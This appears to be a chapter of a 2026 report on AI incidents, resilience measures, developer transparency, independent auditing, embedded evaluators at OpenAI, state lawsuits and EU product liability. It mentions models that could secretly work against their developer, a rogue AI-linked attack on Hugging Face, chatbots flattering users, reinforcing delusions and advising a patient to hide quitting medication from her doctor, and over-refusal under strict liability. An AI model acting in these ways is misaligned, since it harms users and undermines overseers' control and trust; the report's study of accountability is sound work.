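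Journalists are more likely to report incidents with features such as a famous victim, a striking picture or a lawsuit. They may never hear about patients who take a slightly wrong dose and feel ill for a day, because the patients themselves may not connect the two. Suppose journalists report half of all fake videos of politicians but only one in 1,000 wrong doses from chatbots. A database with 100 fake videos and 10 wrong doses would then reflect 200 actual videos and 10,000 actual wrong doses. In the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Incident overview*, malicious actors are the domain with the most reported incidents. That domain may also have the most incidents overall, but the ranking would look the same if journalists preferred stories about misuse to stories about malfunctions.

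Incidents inside companies are the hardest to see. No press database could have included the Medicare breach for three months, and if OpenAI had not disclosed it, there might still be no entry. Mandatory reports will fill part of this gap for regulators, but less of it for everyone else. California exempts the reports it receives from its public records law and will publish only anonymised yearly summaries.

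Press databases are still useful for finding out what can go wrong. A hospital listing hazards for its chatbot could search them for cases its staff hadn't thought of, but it shouldn't use them to decide which hazard is most likely.

### Societal resilience

The 2025 edition of the Singapore Consensus divided AI safety research into assessing risks, building safe systems and controlling them after deployment. In 2026, Casper and Mindermann added a fourth pillar, societal resilience, which is the ability of institutions and the public to withstand and recover from harms that nobody prevented. They cited the growing number of misuse and malfunction incidents as evidence that prevention alone is not enough. Resilience also works regardless of which model caused the harm, including an open-weight model with its safeguards removed.

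AI models have become very good at finding flaws in software. Casper and Mindermann report that the number of real vulnerabilities found in some critical software rose by over 1,000%. Defenders can use these discoveries to repair the software, but attackers can use them until everyone has installed the repair. HeadTopics quotes Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, as saying that the time between detecting a vulnerability and exploiting it had shrunk from about two and a half years to about 10 hours. He did not explain how either figure was calculated, but Cyber Daily reports a warning from national cybersecurity agencies that is consistent with this trend.

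If 10 hours is right, a hospital that installs updates once a month will nearly always be too late. If a flaw and its fix are published together at a random time, the hospital would be exposed for about 350 hours on average after attacks begin. Daily updates would still come too late for 58% of flaws, but they would cut the average exposure to about four hours.

Updating faster causes more interruptions, and sometimes an update breaks something. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* advises boards to accept that online services will be briefly unavailable more often. That is sensible for a hospital's booking page but not for an infusion pump. NCSC New Zealand's *How to Act Now to Prepare for Frontier AI* recommends automatic updates where the operational impact is low, and replacing or isolating old systems where possible. This is standard security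 advice with a shorter deadline. The agencies base it on experience, and nobody can yet measure how well it works against AI-assisted attacks, nor will they be able to for some time.

**Screening DNA orders.** Commercial suppliers of custom DNA can compare each order with the sequences of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. Casper and Mindermann want such screening worldwide, because it makes a model's advice harder to turn into a weapon. The beginners in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues did not have to pass this screening, because the researchers gave them their materials.

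In October 2025, a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that common screening programs had missed many test sequences designed to be hard to recognise. After an update, the programs caught about 97% of those most likely to be dangerous. This is good evidence that the software can keep up when researchers warn its makers first. It is weaker evidence of real protection, which depends on the least careful supplier. If nine in ten suppliers screen their orders, a determined buyer will look for one that doesn't, so the suppliers that don't screen may matter more than those that do.

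**Labelling AI-generated material.** A developer can hide a watermark in an image, a video or a text, or attach a record of where the file came from. The EU AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated material in a form that software can read. According to Casper and Mindermann, the main barriers to labelling are standardisation and adoption, since much of the technology already exists. A 2025 audit supports this: journalists at the publication *Indicator* posted about 500 AI-generated images and videos on large platforms, several of which had promised to label such material, and the platforms labelled only about 30% of them.

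At that rate, viewers can learn almost nothing from a missing label. If half of the pictures in a feed are AI-generated and 30% of those have labels, 41% of the unlabelled pictures are AI-generated. If 95% of the AI-generated pictures had labels, that share would fall to about 5%, and people could begin to rely on the labels. But open-weight models can produce material without a mark, and a screenshot can lose the attached record. Labels also did not make AI-written messages less persuasive in the research that Hackenburg and colleagues cite. Labelling is most promising for showing that a genuine photograph is genuine, because an honest photographer wants to keep the record attached.

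**Help for victims of image abuse.** A woman whose colleagues are sharing a fake nude picture of her needs it taken down fast, and a label on it doesn't help her. *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (2024) describes an experiment in which researchers posted 50 AI-generated nude images on X and then reported them. X removed all 25 images reported as copyright violations within about a day, but none of the 25 reported as non-consensual nudity within three weeks. The experiment covered one platform and few images, but it suggests that legal pressure matters more than technical ability, since copyright law gave X a strong reason to act.

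The United States has since created similar pressure for intimate images through the Take It Down Act of 2025, which requires platforms to remove them, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. Repeating the experiment would show whether platforms comply. Victims can also use services such as StopNCII, which computes a digital fingerprint of a picture on the victim's own device, so that participating platforms can block copies without receiving the original. This doesn't work on sites that refuse to take part, and it doesn't block a new fake made from the same photo, because the new image has a different fingerprint.

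Even removing an image within 48 hours is too late if a whole school saw it on the first evening. The pupil in it may need counselling, a teacher who knows what to do and perhaps the police, and none of these depends on finding out which model made the image.

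## Who checks the developer, and who answers for harm?

Holding a developer to account takes three steps. The developer has to disclose what it did, someone independent has to check it, and someone with power has to penalize the developer or obtain compensation for the people who were hurt. A right to compensation is little use to a patient who can't find out which version of a chatbot gave her the wrong dose. All three steps were still weak at the end of 2026. Most large developers disclosed little and largely set the terms for outside checks, and the biggest lawsuits over chatbots had only just begun.

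### What developers disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores 13 companies on how much they publish about their most important model. A company gets one point for each of the 100 indicators it satisfies. The indicators cover how the company built the model (such as its data sources and the energy it used), the model itself, and its use and effects after release. Seven companies submitted their own reports. The researchers compiled the other six from public information, using AI agents to help search and checking their findings by hand.

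| Companies | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
| Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
| Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |

IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The average was 41, down from 58 in 2024 but above the 37 of 2023.

Part of the fall since 2024 comes from changes to the index. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) made several indicators harder to satisfy and scored four companies for the first time, including xAI and Midjourney. But some companies also disclosed less. In 2024, AI21 Labs published the computing power and energy used for its model, but in 2025 it did not. Meta's score fell by 29 points and OpenAI's by 14.

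No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlaps with the tests it reports results on, so outsiders can't tell whether a good score reflects ability or memorised questions. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses disclosed much more than the rest, probably because business customers, unlike people using a chatbot at home, can demand answers before signing a contract.

The index measures disclosure, so IBM's score of 95 doesn't mean its models are safer than anyone else's. The index also covers models that have since been replaced, such as OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 3.

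### What an auditor can find out

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for independent auditors to verify leading developers' claims about safety and security, and to assess their systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditors would have secure access to information the public can't see. Publishing more would not be enough, because some details are legitimately secret and others make sense only to experts. This kind of auditing did not yet exist when Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues reviewed the field in December 2025, and most outside evaluators could use a model only as an ordinary customer would.

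What an auditor can conclude depends on the access. The table combines points made by Brundage and colleagues with the test results described earlier.

| Access | What the auditor can establish | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the service | How often it fails on the questions tried | How it handles other questions, and what the developer's unreleased models do |
| The model's internals, including versions without filters | Whether a dangerous ability remains behind the refusals, and which safeguard is doing the work | Which version and settings customers actually get, and why the developer released it |
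| Company records and interviews with staff | What the developer knew, which results it left out of its reports, and how it uses models internally | How the model behaves in situations that nobody recorded, and whether the records are complete |

SecureBio's finding about GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, depended on access to versions without filters, and the evidence of the Medicare breach was in OpenAI's internal records.

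Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit can be right about what it examined and still mislead people about the company. The auditor may test the flagship product while a riskier model runs inside the company with wider permissions. The developer may relax a filter a week after the audit. Components that are safe separately may be unsafe together, for example when a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat is given tools and a long task. Even if the public service is well protected, a thief may be able to copy the model from a poorly protected server. They conclude that auditors should examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions, and that a finding should expire when the conditions it depended on change.

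They also propose four levels of assurance, so that readers of an audit know how much of it depends on trusting the company. The lowest level matches the best current practice. The next requires more access to non-public information, and they recommend it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, but neither of the top two levels is feasible yet. For now, readers of an audit have to assume that the company was honest about at least some of what it showed the auditor.

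Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI models and would get more work if developers adopted the proposal. That is a reason to scrutinise the cost of audits, which developers would pass on to customers, but it doesn't weaken the argument that outsiders can't verify claims about things they aren't allowed to see.

### Secrets, money and uninvited researchers

Developers have a fair reason to limit auditors' access. An auditor who copied a model's parameters, or described a weakness in a filter too precisely, could do more damage than the audit prevented. Other industries handle this by letting a few auditors read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. The company's board, and in some cases a regulator, can then receive the full report while the public gets a shorter one. This works as long as the auditor,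 not the company, decides whether the shorter version is a fair summary.

Auditors find it harder to be independent when the company they examine pays them or can refuse to invite them back. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* quotes Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, who asks who will pay for the evaluators' work. Most of the evaluators are small non-profits, and an evaluator that refuses a company's money still needs its permission to examine it.

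Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties, that people wait before moving between auditing and industry, and that standard terms stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. They also want a body that supervises the auditors and can withdraw their accreditation. They model this body on the board that the US Congress created in 2002 to oversee financial auditors, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom.

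Researchers who test a model without an invitation are more independent, but they take a legal risk. Testing whether a chatbot will write threats, for example, requires asking it for threats. This may break the terms of service, and the operator's software may flag it as misuse. The operator may then close the account or even sue. *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (Freedom to Tinker, 2024) reports that many speakers at a 2024 workshop supported "safe harbours", which would protect these researchers from legal action and account suspensions. Brundage and colleagues would grant this protection only to people who work in good faith and follow established practice. Without these conditions, anyone caught misusing a model could claim to be doing research.

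### The embedded evaluators of 2026

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI allowed an investigation by two staff members of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and a researcher from another organisation. They had six days on site in total. There was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers. An investigation on this scale can establish roughly what happened in one incident, but not how a company usually works.

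In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to place independent evaluators inside his company. OpenAI's Sam Altman soon promised the same, with "employee-like access". On 16 November the company announced OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, with four organisations taking part. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks:

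- Apollo Research examines whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR assesses alignment and monitoring, concentrating on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning.
- Transluce looks for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of how well training has aligned its models.
- Goodfire analyses models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers, and will publish what it finds.

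The assessors have less access than an employee would. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons, and chooses which staff Apollo may speak to. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

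Assessors can miss a serious problem if the company controls whom they interview. Suppose 5 of 200 employees know about the problem and assessors speak to 20. If the assessors choose the 20 at random, they have about a 41% chance of meeting at least one of the five. The chance can be zero if the company chooses, even when the manager who draws up the list doesn't know about the problem and just picks the people responsible for the official tests.

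Outside assessments also depend on employees feeling free to talk to evaluators. OpenAI says it dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but one of the two wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If so, the dismissals may make the assessments less informative, whatever the reason for them.

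The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz assesses the programme fairly in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). He welcomes it because OpenAI started it voluntarily and the assessors are credible, but finds that it doesn't fulfil Altman's promise. The assessors will see training data and unreleased models that hardly any outsider could examine a year ago, and they may well discover problems. If they report none, that will provide little evidence about the parts of the company they weren't shown.

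### Who can impose a consequence?

The European Commission holds the broadest powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and tell the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can also require access to source code, which an embedded assessor can only request. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Commission has had these powers for only about four months, and a contested case usually takes longer than that.

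The United States has no comparable federal regulator, so some states have turned to audits. Illinois has passed an audit law, SB 315. California has two relevant bills, described here in their 2025 versions. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register with the state and let the public report misconduct by them. SB 813 would let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify models, and certification would give the developer a defence in injury lawsuits. This would reward developers for submitting to checks, but a patient injured by a certified model might get nothing, and certifiers competing for developers' business would have a reason to be lenient.

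At the federal level, there is only a voluntary White House accord, which executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026. They promised to monitor what their systems can do and whether those systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). MIT Technology Review's *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What’s changed?* (2024) found that a similar set of White House commitments from 2023 had brought more red-teaming and watermarking after a year, but no meaningful transparency or accountability. The new accord has had some effect, since OpenAI cited it when announcing its four assessors.

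A voluntary promise can still have legal consequences if a company breaks it, because many consumer laws prohibit misleading the public. Attorneys general have relied on such laws for most of the public enforcement attempted in America so far. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states sued on 14 October, each in its own courts. The eight allege that OpenAI misled people about ChatGPT's safety while the chatbot reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and coached users to harm themselves. OpenAI points to its parental controls and other protections. The same approach previously won $942 million from Meta, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

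California followed on 16 November with a suit over the Hugging Face attack, which its attorney general, Rob Bonta, describes as one of 80 known incidents. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, an old doctrine against endangering the community. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. OpenAI objects that the state has singled it out for a problem every major developer has found.

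California also wants a penalty of $2,500 per violation, according to *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (Bonk, 2026). The total depends almost entirely on how a court counts violations. OpenAI would owe $200,000, a small sum for the company, if each of the 80 incidents is one violation, but $2.5 billion if a misleading promise of safety counts once for each of a million customers.

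These suits contain allegations, and none filed this autumn has had time to reach a verdict. If broken safety promises lead to lawsuits, cautious lawyers will advise companies to promise less, unless the law requires specific commitments.

### Tracing an injury

Suppose a patient takes an outdated dose of warfarin on the hospital chatbot's advice and suffers a serious bleed. The developer trained the model, a software company built the chatbot, the hospital supplied the medication list, and a pharmacist may have approved the answer. If the pharmacist was careless, the hospital will usually have to pay as her employer. Otherwise each company can blame another, and the records that would show who was at fault are spread among them.

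Even with all the records, causation may be uncertain. In most civil cases the patient has to show that the error more likely than not caused her injury. Suppose 2 in 1,000 such patients bleed on the correct dose and 6 in 1,000 on the outdated one. The probability that the wrong dose caused her bleed is then

(6 − 2) / 6 ≈ 67%.

Now suppose there is a 70% chance that she took the dose because of the chatbot and a 30% chance that she was following an old label on the packet. A court that multiplied the probabilities of the steps in her claim would get only 47% and reject it, while a court that considered each step separately might accept it.

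The rule works worst for small effects on many people. If a chatbot raised the risk of some injury by 20%, 120 people would be injured instead of 100. Each could show only a 17% probability that the chatbot caused their injury, so all of them would lose, and the developer would pay nothing for the 20 extra injuries. Emotional dependence and flattery may well do harm of this kind. Regulators and attorneys general can deal with it better because they can act against a practice without proving what caused a particular person's injury.

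The rules for developers have the same gap. Brundage and colleagues compared these rules with four categories of risk, one of which covers harms such as addiction to AI and the encouragement of self-harm. California's and New York's laws on frontier models omit this category, and the European code of practice covers it only in part, even though many of the lawsuits are about such harms.

### The private lawsuits

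In the best-known early case, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a company that offers chatbot companions, after her 14-year-old son's suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed Garcia's main claims to proceed and treated the app as a product for some of them. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused her son's death.

OpenAI now faces dozens of private suits. IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the family of a 15-year-old boy sued over his suicide, and two other people alleged that months of manipulation by ChatGPT had made them psychotic. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss a claim over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company argues that it could not have known what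 the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone that could have prevented the attack. To impose such a duty on any company, courts would have to decide how much suspicion is enough, and a low threshold would mean reporting many innocent users to the police.

A suit filed on 27 October is closest to the hospital's situation. A 31-year-old software engineer with epilepsy asked ChatGPT about reducing her medication. Her parents say it first recommended medical supervision, but then drew up a plan to cut the daily dose from 400 milligrams to zero in about 25 days and advised her to hide this from a doctor. She died in February 2026. The medical examiner gave the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy and found little of the drug in her body. IBTimes UK's *Woman, 31, Tragically Passes After ChatGPT Allegedly Assures Her* points out that these findings don't establish that ChatGPT caused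 her death. People with epilepsy sometimes die this way while taking their medication, though stopping a drug that controls seizures is dangerous.

The parents' legal argument is new and compares two of OpenAI's published rules for its models. Users can't override the refusal to reproduce copyrighted text, but the guidance against regulated medical advice has less authority. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* quotes their complaint: "Defendants knew how to build the guardrail Bowen needed." The comparison is good evidence that OpenAI could have set a stricter rule on medical advice. It is weaker evidence that a ban on all advice about prescriptions would be right, because more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health, and some of them have nobody else to ask. A narrower rule against helping users plan withdrawal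 from a prescribed drug would be easier to defend. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said that newer models are better at recognising when someone needs urgent care.

### The new European Product Liability Directive

An American plaintiff who claims negligence must show that the developer was careless. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026, keeps Europe's rule of strict liability and explicitly extends it to software. The injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anybody was at fault. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

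The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) sets out the main changes. The directive covers AI systems, including those that run as online services. Courts can order a company to hand over evidence, and if it doesn't, they presume the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. A company also stays liable for defects that arise after the sale from its own updates or from its failure to supply necessary safety updates. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) adds that compensation can cover medically recognised psychological harm, which matters for many claims against chatbots.

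This would be an improvement for the patient with the bleed. She could claim against the company that sold the chatbot and, if the model itself was defective, against its developer, and a court could order them to produce their logs. She would still face uncertainty about causation, although the directive lets courts presume a causal link in some cases.

The directive doesn't help everyone:

- It covers only products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Courts may have to decide when an update to an older chatbot makes it a new product.
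- Only people can claim, not companies, so Hugging Face could not have used it. An agent that a developer is still testing internally isn't on the market in any case.
- It doesn't cover purely financial losses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that a company selling an agent under its own brand will be liable for injuries but not for money the agent loses.
- Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt, though a company that builds it into a commercial product can be liable.

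There is also some doubt about whether product liability covers advice. Information as such isn't a product, and in 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not a defective product although it had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. A developer might argue that a chatbot's wrong answer is information too. The chatbot is probably better regarded as software, which is defective if it recommends dangerous doses, but no court has settled the point under the new rules.

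EU member states are not equally ready for the new Product Liability Directive. Germany had made significant progress by late October, while Spain was at an early stage, according to The Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Ireland had not published a draft law by 4 December, though its government had said it would meet the deadline. Italy has gone further than the directive in one respect. Since 30 September, people harmed by an AI system there have been able to claim directly from the liability insurer, according to Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework*. In Britain, the Law Commission has proposed treating software as a product, but its final report isn't due until late 2027.

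### For and against strict liability

The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to sue over harm caused by somebody's fault, but later withdrew it. After the incidents of 2026, some members of the European Parliament want new liability rules for AI. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, discusses gaps in the current rules with one of them, Brando Benifei, including how hard it is to assign responsibility along the chain of companies behind a system. A Green member told Stanciuc (2026) that harmful AI should no more be called innovative than a phone charger that explodes. Stanciuc's article, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that even the centrist groups disagree about liability.

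There are good arguments for strict liability. It spares an injured person from having to prove that the developer was careless, which is hard when the developer holds the information about how the model was trained and tested. Making developers pay for injuries from any defect also gives them a financial reason to look for better precautions than the usual ones, which they lack if only careless developers have to pay. This is valuable in a field where nobody has settled what the proper precautions are. It also seems fair that the company that profits from a product should pay for the damage, especially when the victim never chose to use the product.

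On the other hand, strict liability could lead to more over-refusal, because a developer would pay for the injuries its model causes but get no reward for most of those it prevents. Suppose a free chatbot's answers about medicines save 50 people a year from serious injury and injure 5 others. Society is better off with the service, but if the developer has to compensate the five, refusing all questions about medicines may be its cheapest option. Strict liability could also drive out small developers that can't get insurance, and it would be unfair to make a developer pay for harm from a use that it had forbidden and couldn't have prevented.

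The European rule partly addresses this objection, because an injury alone is not enough for liability. A court can consider what a product was for and how someone used it when deciding whether it was defective. That seems a reasonable compromise for ordinary injuries, as long as courts don't treat every wrong answer as a defect.

Liability doesn't work for catastrophes, because a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a developer worth €50 billion runs a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 of causing €500 billion of damage. The expected damage is €500 million a year, but the developer can expect to pay only €50 million of it. The developer would therefore lose money on a safeguard that removed the risk for €100 million a year, even though the safeguard would prevent five times that much expected damage. Compulsory insurance would bring what the developer pays closer to the expected damage if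 insurers offered enough cover and charged careless developers more. For the largest risks, somebody has to be able to stop the developer before the harm occurs.
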